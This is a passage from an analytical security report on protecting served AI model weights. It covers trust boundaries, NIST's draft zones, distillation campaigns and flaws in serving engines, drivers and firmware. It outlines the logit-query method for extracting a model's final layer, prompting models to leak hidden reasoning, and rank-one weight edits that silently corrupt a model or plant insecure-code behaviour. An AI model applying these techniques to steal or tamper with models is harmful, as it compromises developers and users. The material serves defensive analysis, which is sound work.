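Porting a model to several types of chip lets the developer use whatever is available and lets the operator match chips to the work. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that Nvidia's H20 does well at decode but has too little computing power for prefill, so it makes sense to pair it with a different chip. In the SemiAnalysis tests, at 50 tokens a second per user, an H200 handles 982 tokens a second, compared with 74 for an H100. Memory is a likely reason, since eight H100s have 640 GB in total and can't hold DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits per weight. Software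 differences may also contribute. A developer that can only get H100s may need 13 times as many chips to provide the same service.

The separate code for each type of chip can also change fast. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed one model on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD hardware and reported a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. Security staff can hardly review software thoroughly while engineers are rewriting it that quickly. Different chips also suit different number formats. The Huawei system uses 8-bit integers, while the *ISER-MoE* tests used a 4-bit Nvidia format. The developer may therefore have to store a separate version of the model for each type of chip, and the 4-bit version would be half as large for a thief to copy.

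### One secure site or six ordinary ones

DeepSeek's day of traffic can serve as a worked example. A single site with 278 servers could meet the peak, and with an average of 226.75 in use, utilisation would be 82%. But a power failure there would stop the whole service. If the developer wants *n* equal sites, any one of which can fail without an interruption, the other *n* − 1 must be able to carry the peak:

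$$\text{servers} = 278\times\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

Two sites therefore need 556 servers and six sites need 334. The table uses DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour for all three options and leaves out the extra cost of guards and secure buildings.

| | One secure site | Two secure sites | Six sites on three clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 278 | 556 | 334 |
| Average utilisation | 82% | 41% | 68% |
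| Rent per day | $107,000 | $214,000 | $128,000 |
| Round trip for the most distant users | About 160 ms | Up to 160 ms | Perhaps 50 ms |
| Operators | The developer | The developer | The developer and three clouds |
| If one site fails | Service stops | Service continues | Service continues |

The single site has the best utilisation of the three, but the need for a backup makes it unattractive. A second secure site doubles the hardware, while a sixth ordinary one adds little. Switching off the spare machines wouldn't save the developer much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the building cost is spread over five years, running costs are only about a tenth of the total.

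Two secure sites cost about two-thirds more than six ordinary ones. At the rate of price decline Roodman and Bye measured, the secure sites would take roughly ten weeks to reach the ordinary sites' current cost. A developer might accept that lag for a dangerous model, but customers comparing prices on any given day would see the full difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the secure option. A developer could keep its flagship at one site and fall back on a less sensitive model elsewhere during an outage. It could also fill quiet hours with discounted jobs that can wait, which need no new code on the machines. The six-site figure also assumes that requests can move freely between sites. If residency rules confine each of three regions to its own pair of sites, each region needs capacity for twice its own peak, which eliminates the saving.

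A large deployment may be easier to defend than a small one. When hundreds of identical machines only serve one model, a security team has a single software build to check and can investigate any machine that behaves differently from the rest. Thirty machines in a small region, with two types of chip and a cloud company's other customers on the same hardware, could well take more work to defend, and fewer security staff would be watching them.

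## Where are the trust boundaries in a serving system?

Only some systems in a data centre handle a model's weights. The program that checks a customer's account, for example, doesn't need them. Three kinds of traffic run through a typical serving system: the weights on their way to the accelerators, the customers' requests and answers, and the commands and records that engineers use to manage the machines. Following each shows where someone could read the weights. Companies' designs differ and few are public, so the description below is general. It assumes an ordinary deployment without confidential computing.

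### How the weights reach the accelerators

Before starting a replica, a server fetches the encrypted weights file from storage and the key from a key management service, which should first check that the server has permission to run the model. Someone who controls only the storage can copy the file but can't read it without the key, so it makes sense for different people to control the storage and the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers serving secret models on other companies' machines, similarly gives whoever releases the keys no administrative control over the host by default.

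On the server, a loader program decrypts the file, usually in host memory, and sends the weights over a short link to the accelerators. For a trillion-weight model on eight chips, each chip receives 125 GB. Once the host's memory contains plaintext weights, separating the file from the key no longer helps. On a rented machine, the cloud company also runs a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The AI developer Cohere warns in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". Even if the host's copy is deleted after loading, the host's driver still controls the accelerators and can usually read their memory.

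The accelerators also exchange data with each other, over links such as Nvidia's NVLink within a rack and networks such as InfiniBand between racks. Most of this traffic is intermediate results. Weights cross these links when a new replica copies them from a running one, or when the operator duplicates a busy expert. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI data centres rely on remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write designated parts of another's memory without involving the other's processor. This is fast partly because it bypasses the operating system and some of the checks it would make. Existing standards don't cover such networks well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where accelerator and management networks need additional controls.

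### Requests and answers

A customer's prompt arrives at a gateway, which identifies the customer, counts tokens, enforces rate limits and may block some prompts. A scheduler then picks a replica with spare capacity, or one machine for prefill and another for decode. There the serving engine, the program that runs the model, combines the prompt with other customers' requests and starts the computation on the accelerators. The answer returns through output filters, which look for content the developer doesn't want to release.

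A 500-token answer takes up about 2 KB, at about four bytes per token. The gateway, the scheduler and the filters need only this text and some account details. A filter may be a small model, but someone who stole it wouldn't get the main model.

Unlike other parts of the system, the serving engine both processes text that strangers wrote and controls the accelerators that hold the weights. If a flaw in the engine let a crafted request run code, a customer could reach the weights without taking over the gateway.

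### Management traffic

Engineers have to install software, collect measurements and find out why machines fail. Most of the measurements, such as temperatures and response times, are harmless, but crash dumps are riskier. When a program fails, the operating system can save a copy of the program's memory for engineers to study. If weights were in that memory, they are now in an ordinary file, and an automatic system may forward it to a support team, where many more people have access to it than had access to the server. An operator can turn crash dumps off, but then has less information for diagnosing faults. Debugging tools pose a similar problem on a live machine because they read another program's memory.

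*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a similar problem in consumer software, where the secret is the user's prompt. It separates four boundaries and shows that securing one doesn't secure another. A serving program may properly clear a prompt from memory while its wrapper writes the same prompt to disk. Likewise, an operator who encrypts the weights in storage and guards the host's memory can still leak them through an overlooked diagnostic file.

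Control of deployment gives an intruder the most power. Anyone who can update the serving engine can install a version that writes out the weights, and the key service will give that version the key unless it checks which program is requesting it. Hardware management is almost as sensitive. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it works independently of the host's operating system, can install firmware and controls how the machine starts.

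### The main boundaries

For each boundary, the table lists the side farther from the weights first. The last column describes what an attacker who has taken over that side gets without breaking into anything else.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who controls each side | Weights readable there? | What an intruder on the first side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer / gateway | Prompts and answers | The customer; the developer or cloud company | No | That customer's prompts and answers |
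| Gateway / serving engine | Prompts, answers, account details | Gateway staff; inference staff | No | Many customers' prompts and answers, and free use of the model |
| Storage / loader | Encrypted weights file | Storage administrators; inference staff | No | A file that is useless without the key |
| Key service / loader | Decryption key | Developer or cloud company; inference staff | No, but the key opens the file | Keys that are useless without the file |
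| Hypervisor or host system / serving engine | Memory contents, processor time | Cloud company; inference staff | Yes | The weights on that host, and its prompts |
| Host / accelerator | Weights during loading, then mostly tokens | Usually one operator | Yes | The weights on the attached accelerators |
| Accelerator / accelerator | Intermediate results, sometimes weights | Usually one operator | Sometimes | Intermediate results, and any weights in transit or in shared memory |
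| Management network / host | Software, settings, measurements, crash dumps | Administrators; inference staff | Yes, in some dumps | Potentially all the weights, by installing new code |

The same row can separate two companies in one service and two teams within a company in another. When Anthropic runs Claude on Azure, Microsoft is on the first side of the hypervisor row and Anthropic is on the second. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is probably on both sides of most rows, so Anthropic depends on how well Amazon separates its own teams from each other.

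Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared machines. Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators worry about malicious code from either. NVIDIA divides the work among seven parties and intends to keep readable weights and model keys from all of them except the model's developer and whoever releases the keys. It trusts the company that runs the machines only to keep the service available. In an ordinary deployment, that company could read the weights, but contracts and internal rules stop it from doing so.

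### NIST's four zones

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, divides a data centre by function into four zones taken from an earlier NIST design for scientific supercomputers. The draft doesn't rank the zones by access to weights, so the last column below is based on the reasoning from the three kinds of traffic.

| Zone | What it contains | Weights readable? |
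|---|---|---|
| Access | The gateway, and data transfer nodes for bulk files | No, if files stay encrypted in transit |
| Data storage | Weights files, training data, customers' documents | No, if the keys are elsewhere |
| Computing | Hosts, accelerators and the networks between them | Yes |
| Management | Deployment, scheduling, monitoring and logs | Rarely, but its staff can change the machines that read them |

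Requests go from the access zone to the computing zone and back. Weights usually enter the data centre through the access zone too, but they pass through a data transfer node instead of the gateway that handles requests. The node moves large files between outside storage and the fast storage inside, so it can carry terabytes, whereas the gateway carries short pieces of text. This makes the node a much better route for stealing a large file, but a security team that treated the whole access zone alike might watch the gateway closely and neglect the node. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites could limit the data rate at these entry and exit points.

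Guo and Tomlinson's threat analysis has 14 parts, several of which have little to do with secrecy. Denial-of-service attacks can stop a model from running, and faulty chips can silently corrupt its results, but neither exposes the weights. For a served model, the more serious threats are insiders, tampered hardware and software, other customers on the same machines, and intruders who break out of a virtual machine into its host. Malicious firmware is a particular concern because it can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, since agents act autonomously with real permissions.

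The draft recommends that operators log queries and answers at the gateway, monitor who uses data and models, and build security into a site from the beginning. They should also use hardware that verifies software before running it, and confidential computing to protect data in use. A person should give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into production. This approval directly addresses the deployment problem, provided the approver can tell what the new software does. The draft also recommends tolerance of hardware faults, which mainly protects availability.

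Zero trust is the practice of checking every user, device and program on each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. It can't protect the weights from a compromised serving engine, because the engine already has legitimate access to them and would pass any further check. Guo and Tomlinson are therefore too optimistic when they write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised, though their claim is plausible when that component is the gateway.

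The draft leaves out the site's perimeter, its staff, the supply chain, and the building, power and cooling controls. NIST plans to cover these subjects separately, although the draft's threat list includes insiders and tampered parts. For a developer that rents machines, the omissions include some of the hardest problems, such as the technician who can open a server. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as dividing responsibility among operators, customers and model owners, with most of the emphasis on operators. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026. The draft is meant as groundwork for later guidelines, so it doesn't yet specify which measures would be enough to protect served weights.

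### A break-in at the gateway and a break-in at the host

An intruder who takes over a gateway that serves a hundred replicas can read customers' prompts, change the answers, steal account credentials and use the model without paying. This could be disastrous for the customers. But the weights never pass through the gateway, so the intruder can get the model's outputs but has no copy of the model to keep using after the developer removes the intruder and replaces the credentials.

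An intruder on one host reaches fewer customers but can do more lasting damage by copying the weights. The developer can repair the host and change every password, but can't take back a stolen copy. If a replica runs on eight accelerators, four per host, each host holds about half the weights. A host's credentials may well give access to the rest, because a server that loads half a file often has permission to read all of it.

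The distinction depends on keeping the gateway separate from the machine that runs the serving engine. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may sit inside the computing zone, for instance to serve AI agents. If it runs on the same host as the serving engine, or if the staff who run it can log in to that host, an intruder at the gateway needs far fewer steps to reach the weights.

Some designs stop the gateway from reading even the prompts. In Cohere's encrypted service, the customer's software encrypts each request and only the protected area on the server can decrypt it, so the load balancer in between can't read it. This protects customers from a compromised gateway, but it also prevents the gateway from filtering prompts or detecting suspicious ones, which NIST's draft recommends. Those checks have to move inside the protected area, which adds code to the area that holds the weights.

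### What a customer can learn without breaking in

Anyone with an account can study a model's behavior, speed and cost, and roughly guess its size, but this reveals little of importance. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that the structure of language models is largely standard and often public, and treats the learned weights as the provider's main secret.

In 2024, customers could learn something much more precise. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary interface. A model's last step turns an internal list of *h* numbers into one score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

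$$z = W\,g(p).$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the internal list, *z* is the list of scores, and *W* is a matrix of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns. Every *z* is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns, and *h* is much smaller than *l*, so the scores can't vary freely. An attacker who collects more than *h* lists of scores will find that only *h* of them are linearly independent, which reveals *h*, the model's width. The same lists reveal *W* up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*, so the attacker obtains *WG* instead of *W*.

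OpenAI's API didn't show customers all of a model's token scores, but it let them adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. For less than $20 in total, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results but asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. They estimated that extracting the full final layers of the two GPT-3.5 versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so, to protect the weights.

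The final layer is a small part of a model. Llama 65B, an open model on which they tested the method, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has

$$8{,}192\times 32{,}000 \approx 262\ \text{million weights},$$

or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the functions between layers break the simple relationship that the method relies on.

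After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their interfaces in ways that blocked it or made it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include removing the option to adjust scores, forbidding it when probabilities are displayed, and adding noise. Each defence makes the interface less useful to honest customers, some of whom used the adjustments to control the form of the model's answers. The attack is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a minor convenience in a public interface can leak actual weights.

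### Copying the weights and training an imitation

A customer can also benefit from a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to pass skills from one model to another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms.

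The reported scale grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million over the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude, showing those customers Claude's answers, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training.

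If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 600 GB of text, more than half the size of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. All of it would have left through the gateway as normal service. A company that collects such text still needs its own model to train on it, and the result will resemble the original more closely on some tasks than on others. Someone who copies the weights can run the original immediately.

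An imitation of Claude can still be dangerous. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could pass on abilities useful in biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. It adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the imitation.

The accusations deserve some caution because the AI companies making them compete with the accused and hold most of the evidence. OpenAI reported a similar campaign against its models in September 2026, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking parts of the campaign to people at Moonshot. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) supports the general picture and calls distillation the core of the six accused companies'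 development strategy. But the advisory has at least one error in its dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

The campaign that OpenAI reported targeted its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The exact text of this reasoning is especially useful for training an imitation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing it, without breaking any encryption or getting into any database. The attackers stayed on the customer's side of the boundary in the first row of the table.

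The defences therefore belong mostly at the gateway and in the model's own training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated accounts, and enforcement, used together. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal tests extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

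Determined distillers can make many attempts, however. Anthropic described one lab that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would still produce about 24 successes. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers. This would make the stolen text less useful, but a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers without knowing why.

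In public discussion, "theft" often refers to both distillation and the copying of weights. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April 2026. The passage CNAS quotes concerns the "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities", which is possible without obtaining any weights.

Distillation and weight theft call for different precautions. Limiting who may use a model makes it harder to imitate, because an imitator needs the model's answers. By September 2026, Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which weren't open to the general public. Limiting access does much less to prevent someone from copying the weights, since every machine that serves the model holds them in memory as plaintext, even if the model has only ten customers.

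## Which software and firmware must be trusted with served weights?

The program that runs a model depends on outside libraries, an operating system, drivers and several small computers inside the server. A flaw in almost any of these can expose the weights. The lowest layers are the hardest to inspect because they are firmware, the software built into devices such as network cards, and the operating system can monitor little of what firmware does.

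The table lists the layers of an ordinary server, without confidential computing, from top to bottom.

| Layer | What it can read or change | Who writes it | Who can update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | The weights and prompts on its host | The model's developer, or open projects such as vLLM | Whoever deploys the service |
| Deep-learning libraries | The same, since they run inside the engine | Chip makers, PyTorch's maintainers, many small projects | Whoever builds the engine |
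| Container runtime | Everything in the containers it starts | Open projects and chip makers | The machine's administrators |
| Operating system | All of the host's memory | Linux contributors and distributors | The machine's administrators |
| Hypervisor | Every virtual machine on the host | Mostly the cloud company | The cloud company |
| Accelerator driver | The accelerators' memory | The chip maker | The machine's administrators |
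| Accelerator firmware | The accelerator's memory and how it works | The chip maker | The operator, using files the chip maker has signed |
| Network card firmware | Data in transit, and any memory the card may reach | Card makers and some cloud companies | The operator |
| Boot firmware | The operating system, before it starts | A few specialist firms and the server makers | The operator |
| Baseboard management controller | Boot settings and firmware, and through them the layers above | The same firms, or an open project | The operator's hardware staff |

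A developer who rents a machine can usually replace a faulty serving engine, perhaps the same day, but has to wait for the cloud company to repair a faulty hypervisor or management controller.

### The serving engine and its libraries

Triton is a serving engine from NVIDIA that many companies use. In August 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz reported a chain of flaws that let an attacker without a password take over a Triton server, and it listed model theft as one possible consequence. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

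In November 2025 another security firm, Oligo, found that several engines passed messages between their internal processes in pickle, a Python format that can run code hidden in the data when it is unpacked. Oligo had first found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, and then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and others. The engines shared it partly because programmers had copied code between projects. Most of the projects fixed it, though Oligo considered SGLang's fix incomplete. An operator who runs two different engines so that a single flaw won't expose both may therefore get less protection than it expects.

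In 2026, researchers reached Ollama, an engine for running models on one's own computer, through a flaw in a neighbouring program, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which is software for running AI agents. They made a lasting change to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NVIDIA patched NemoClaw in August.

The leading closed developers don't usually publish which engines they run, so these flaws are better evidence about this kind of software, which is young and changes quickly, than about the machines that serve Claude or GPT.

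An engine also loads dozens of libraries, and anyone who can slip code into one of them gets the engine's access to the weights. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, the most common deep-learning library, in which a malicious package called torchtriton got into its test builds. PyTorch's maintainers removed the malicious package and renamed their own package of the same name.

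In October 2026, a larger attack of this kind hit LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests from applications to model providers. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that its makers had accidentally published a key in May, then removed the file containing it but forgot to cancel the key. The attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and released a version that stole passwords and access keys. That version stayed on Python's public package index for about two hours. Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, and many of them were probably automatic. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed that version to change every password and key their machine could reach.

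LiteLLM never needs the weights. But the malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. If an engineer had installed the compromised package on a serving host for some minor purpose, the malware would have run alongside the engine.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe in *Hands Off* what a malicious Python module can do to a loaded model. In a lab, they used a published editing method called ROME to rewrite weights in the accelerator's memory and corrupt the model's answers. ROME changes one grid of weights *W* by adding the product of two lists of numbers:

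$$W' = W + u v^{\top}.$$

In Llama 3 70B, a suitable grid has 8,192 × 28,672 weights, or about 235 million. The lists *u* and *v* together have only 36,864 numbers, which take up 74 KB at 16 bits each. A saboteur therefore needs to send very little data over the network, whereas a thief has to get the whole model out. Code that can rewrite the weights can normally read them too, so the lab test is also relevant to theft. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security software designed for ordinary processors misses such changes. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting them.

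### Containers, the operating system and the hypervisor

Operators usually package an engine and its libraries as a container, which has its own files but shares the host's operating system. The container runtime sets up the separation between the container and the host. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to accelerators. In July 2025, Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

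This flaw was most dangerous for cloud companies that run different customers' containers on the same host. If every container on the host comes from the model's developer, an attacker first has to get a malicious container past the developer's checks. A developer can therefore avoid much of the risk by renting whole machines, though some of their capacity will sit idle.

The container runs on an operating system, almost always Linux. The core of Linux, the kernel, can read everything in the host's memory. Linux has about 40 million lines of source code, more than any developer can check, and most of it supports devices that a serving host doesn't have.

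The hypervisor is smaller but controls every virtual machine on the host. In March 2025 Broadcom patched three flaws in its VMware products that Microsoft had found and attackers were already using. Someone with full control of one virtual machine could use them to break out into the hypervisor. The largest clouds run their own hypervisors, so the flaws probably didn't affect the machines that serve Claude or Gemini, but their use shows that attackers look for this kind of escape.

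### Drivers and accelerators

The accelerator driver is part of the kernel, so a flaw in it can compromise the whole host. In October 2025, the security firm Quarkslab showed that an ordinary program could exploit NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver to read and write kernel memory. NVIDIA released a fix that month. Guo and Tomlinson write that accelerators and their firmware and drivers often lack sufficient monitoring.

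An attacker can also exploit faults in the memory chips themselves. Memory cells are packed so tightly that heavy use of one row can flip bits in the next, an effect called Rowhammer. In July 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated it on NVIDIA's A6000 card with an attack they named GPUHammer. The attack cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to The Hacker News (2025).

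A single bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit number has an exponent that sets its size, and flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶:

$$0.37 \times 65{,}536 \approx 24{,}248.$$

A weight that large overwhelms everything it meets in the calculation.

An operator can largely close this flaw by turning on the card's optional error-correction mode, although Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, says no software patch can fix it. The Hacker News reports that this mode can slow inference by up to 10%, in which case the operator needs 11% more cards for the same work. Newer accelerators such as the H100 have error correction built into their memory chips, and the Toronto attack doesn't affect them.

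GPUHammer damages a model without revealing it, but its 2026 successors are more relevant to theft. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes how two research teams, working separately, used bit flips in a graphics card's memory to take control of the host's memory, and hence of the whole machine. The attack works only if the host's IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, is off. The default boot settings leave it off.

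Both teams attacked NVIDIA cards from the older Ampere generation, which use ordinary graphics memory. Flagship models run on accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, so the result may not apply to them. The attacker also has to run a program on the card, which a customer who only sends prompts can't do.

### Network cards, boot firmware and the management controller

A modern network card contains its own processor and can copy data directly to and from host memory. Someone who controlled its firmware could read any memory the IOMMU let the card reach and send the data out without involving the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list network cards among the firmware threats but describe no attack through one.

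Boot firmware, also called UEFI, starts the hardware and loads the operating system, so malicious boot firmware can alter the operating system before any security software runs. Guo and Tomlinson write that attackers could reach this firmware by renting a whole physical server, which gives them full access to the machine, or by breaking into the baseboard management controller.

The baseboard management controller lets administrators manage a server remotely, even when the server is off. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 flaws in controller firmware used in data centres and built working exploits for nine of them, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. NVIDIA warns that one compromised controller can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of servers.

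AMI supplies controller firmware to many server makers. In March 2025 the firmware-security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this firmware, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker skip the login. AMI issued a fix that month, but each server maker had to adapt it and each operator had to install it. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit.

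NVIDIA's DGX AI servers had a similar problem. An earlier flaw in their controller, rated 9.3, let an attacker run code without logging in. NVIDIA addressed it in a security advisory. Eclypsium explains that an intruder could have used the flaw to plant a lasting backdoor and control all the software on the server, including the models.

A cloud customer can sometimes leave such a backdoor for the next customer. Eclypsium showed this in 2019 with an attack it named Cloudborne. The attacker rented a physical server, altered the controller's firmware and returned the machine. The change survived the cloud company's cleaning. IBM, whose cloud Eclypsium had tested, responded by reinstalling the controller's firmware between customers. Any developer that rents extra machines when demand rises and returns them when it falls is exposed to this risk.

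### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a report on a sabotage demonstration it had carried out with NVIDIA. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how an intruder in the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Even if an operator checks the weights file carefully before loading it, a sufficiently privileged component can change the weights in memory afterwards. The report calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), which adds that in one example the researchers altered the weights themselves.

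Small changes to a model could be worse than obvious ones. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could make a model write a particular kind of insecure code. A company using that model to write software might find the problem only after an attacker had exploited it. Geller identifies the host as the easiest target because it has so much software that an intruder could attack.

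The demonstration assumes an attacker who already has deep access to the machine, so it is evidence of what such an attacker could do but doesn't show that the access is easy to get. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) gives a more alarming impression by describing the hardware under major AI models as hackable.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a product that checks the firmware of AI servers, and its product page warns that operators "blindly" trust new hardware to arrive secure. It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA's involvement is harder to explain as marketing, since it has little to gain from publicity about flaws in machines that run its chips, though it does sell security features for them. The central claim is also easy to accept without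 trusting either company, because anything that can write to the memory holding the weights can change them.

### What attackers wanted from AI gateways

Microsoft (2026) described three break-ins in August, all into programs that sit between users and models. The attackers wanted passwords, access keys, a way to return later, and computing power they could turn into money. Microsoft mentioned no theft of weights in any of the three cases.

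The attackers compromised a LiteLLM gateway months before the malicious release in October. They collected the keys it used to reach model providers, copied more keys from its database and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. On a second target, RAGFlow, which lets models search a company's documents, they changed the program so that it sent them each new provider key a customer entered, but they did no mining. On the third, Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they mined cryptocurrency and read secrets belonging to other containers on the machine.

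Gateways of this kind seldom hold model weights. A typical one belongs to a company that uses someone else's model, and it holds the company's keys for paid access. Criminals can use stolen keys to run an expensive model at the victim's expense, which security firms call LLMjacking. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker tried stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the malicious release to see which AI models each account could use.

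Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet and found that 294, nearly 10%, accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's instructions (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways...*, 2026). Wiz also set up decoy servers, which attackers used to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

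The attacks that companies catch mostly aim at access to models. This is some evidence about criminals, who can sell access immediately and would have trouble running a trillion-weight model themselves. It is weak evidence about intelligence agencies, which would avoid anything as conspicuous as cryptocurrency mining.

### AI-found flaws and the pace of patching

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave selected companies and software maintainers early access so they could repair their products before others had similar models. More than 99% of the flaws were unpatched at the time.

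Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Maintainers still have to confirm each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade operators to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to work out from a published patch which flaw it fixes. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack has fallen by more than 1,000 since 2018, though they omit the unit, which is presumably days. In some of the malware from its three cases, Microsoft saw features typical of AI-written code, such as tidy structure and explanatory comments, but it drew no conclusion about who or what had written the malware.

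A large serving fleet can't install a patch instantly. Take the fleet of 37,000 hosts estimated earlier. Suppose the operator can spare 2% of them at a time, and each batch needs 45 minutes to finish its conversations, update, restart and reload the weights. Then one patch takes

$$50 \times 0.75\ \text{hours} = 37.5\ \text{hours}.$$

An operator could patch faster by taking more hosts out of service, but customers would notice the slower replies. Firmware patches take longer because the server maker has to release its own version first. With ten layers to patch, the operator will want to combine patches, which leaves some known flaws open while it waits for the rest of the patches.

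Fast patching also carries a security risk. The malicious LiteLLM release was available for only two hours, so an operator who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided it, but that delay would also leave every published flaw open for an extra day. It makes sense to install urgent repairs quickly, after checking exactly what they change, and to let routine upgrades wait. An internal store of approved packages makes this easier, since the serving machines then never download anything directly from the internet.

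AI-assisted discovery of flaws may still favour the defenders of served weights. A leading developer has some of the best models for finding flaws, and it can use them to search the full source code of its own engine before every release. It has less control over the firmware, which other companies write and often keep secret. For at least the next few years, the security of the lower layers could well improve more slowly than that of the upper ones.

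### How much the usual remedies help

Removing unneeded software is probably the easiest remedy. A container that runs only the engine doesn't need a command line or a program for downloading files, and the attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case used both. But their malware could send stolen data through either of two common download programs or through Python, and an engine written in Python needs Python to run. A smaller container would also have kept LiteLLM and its October malware off the serving hosts.

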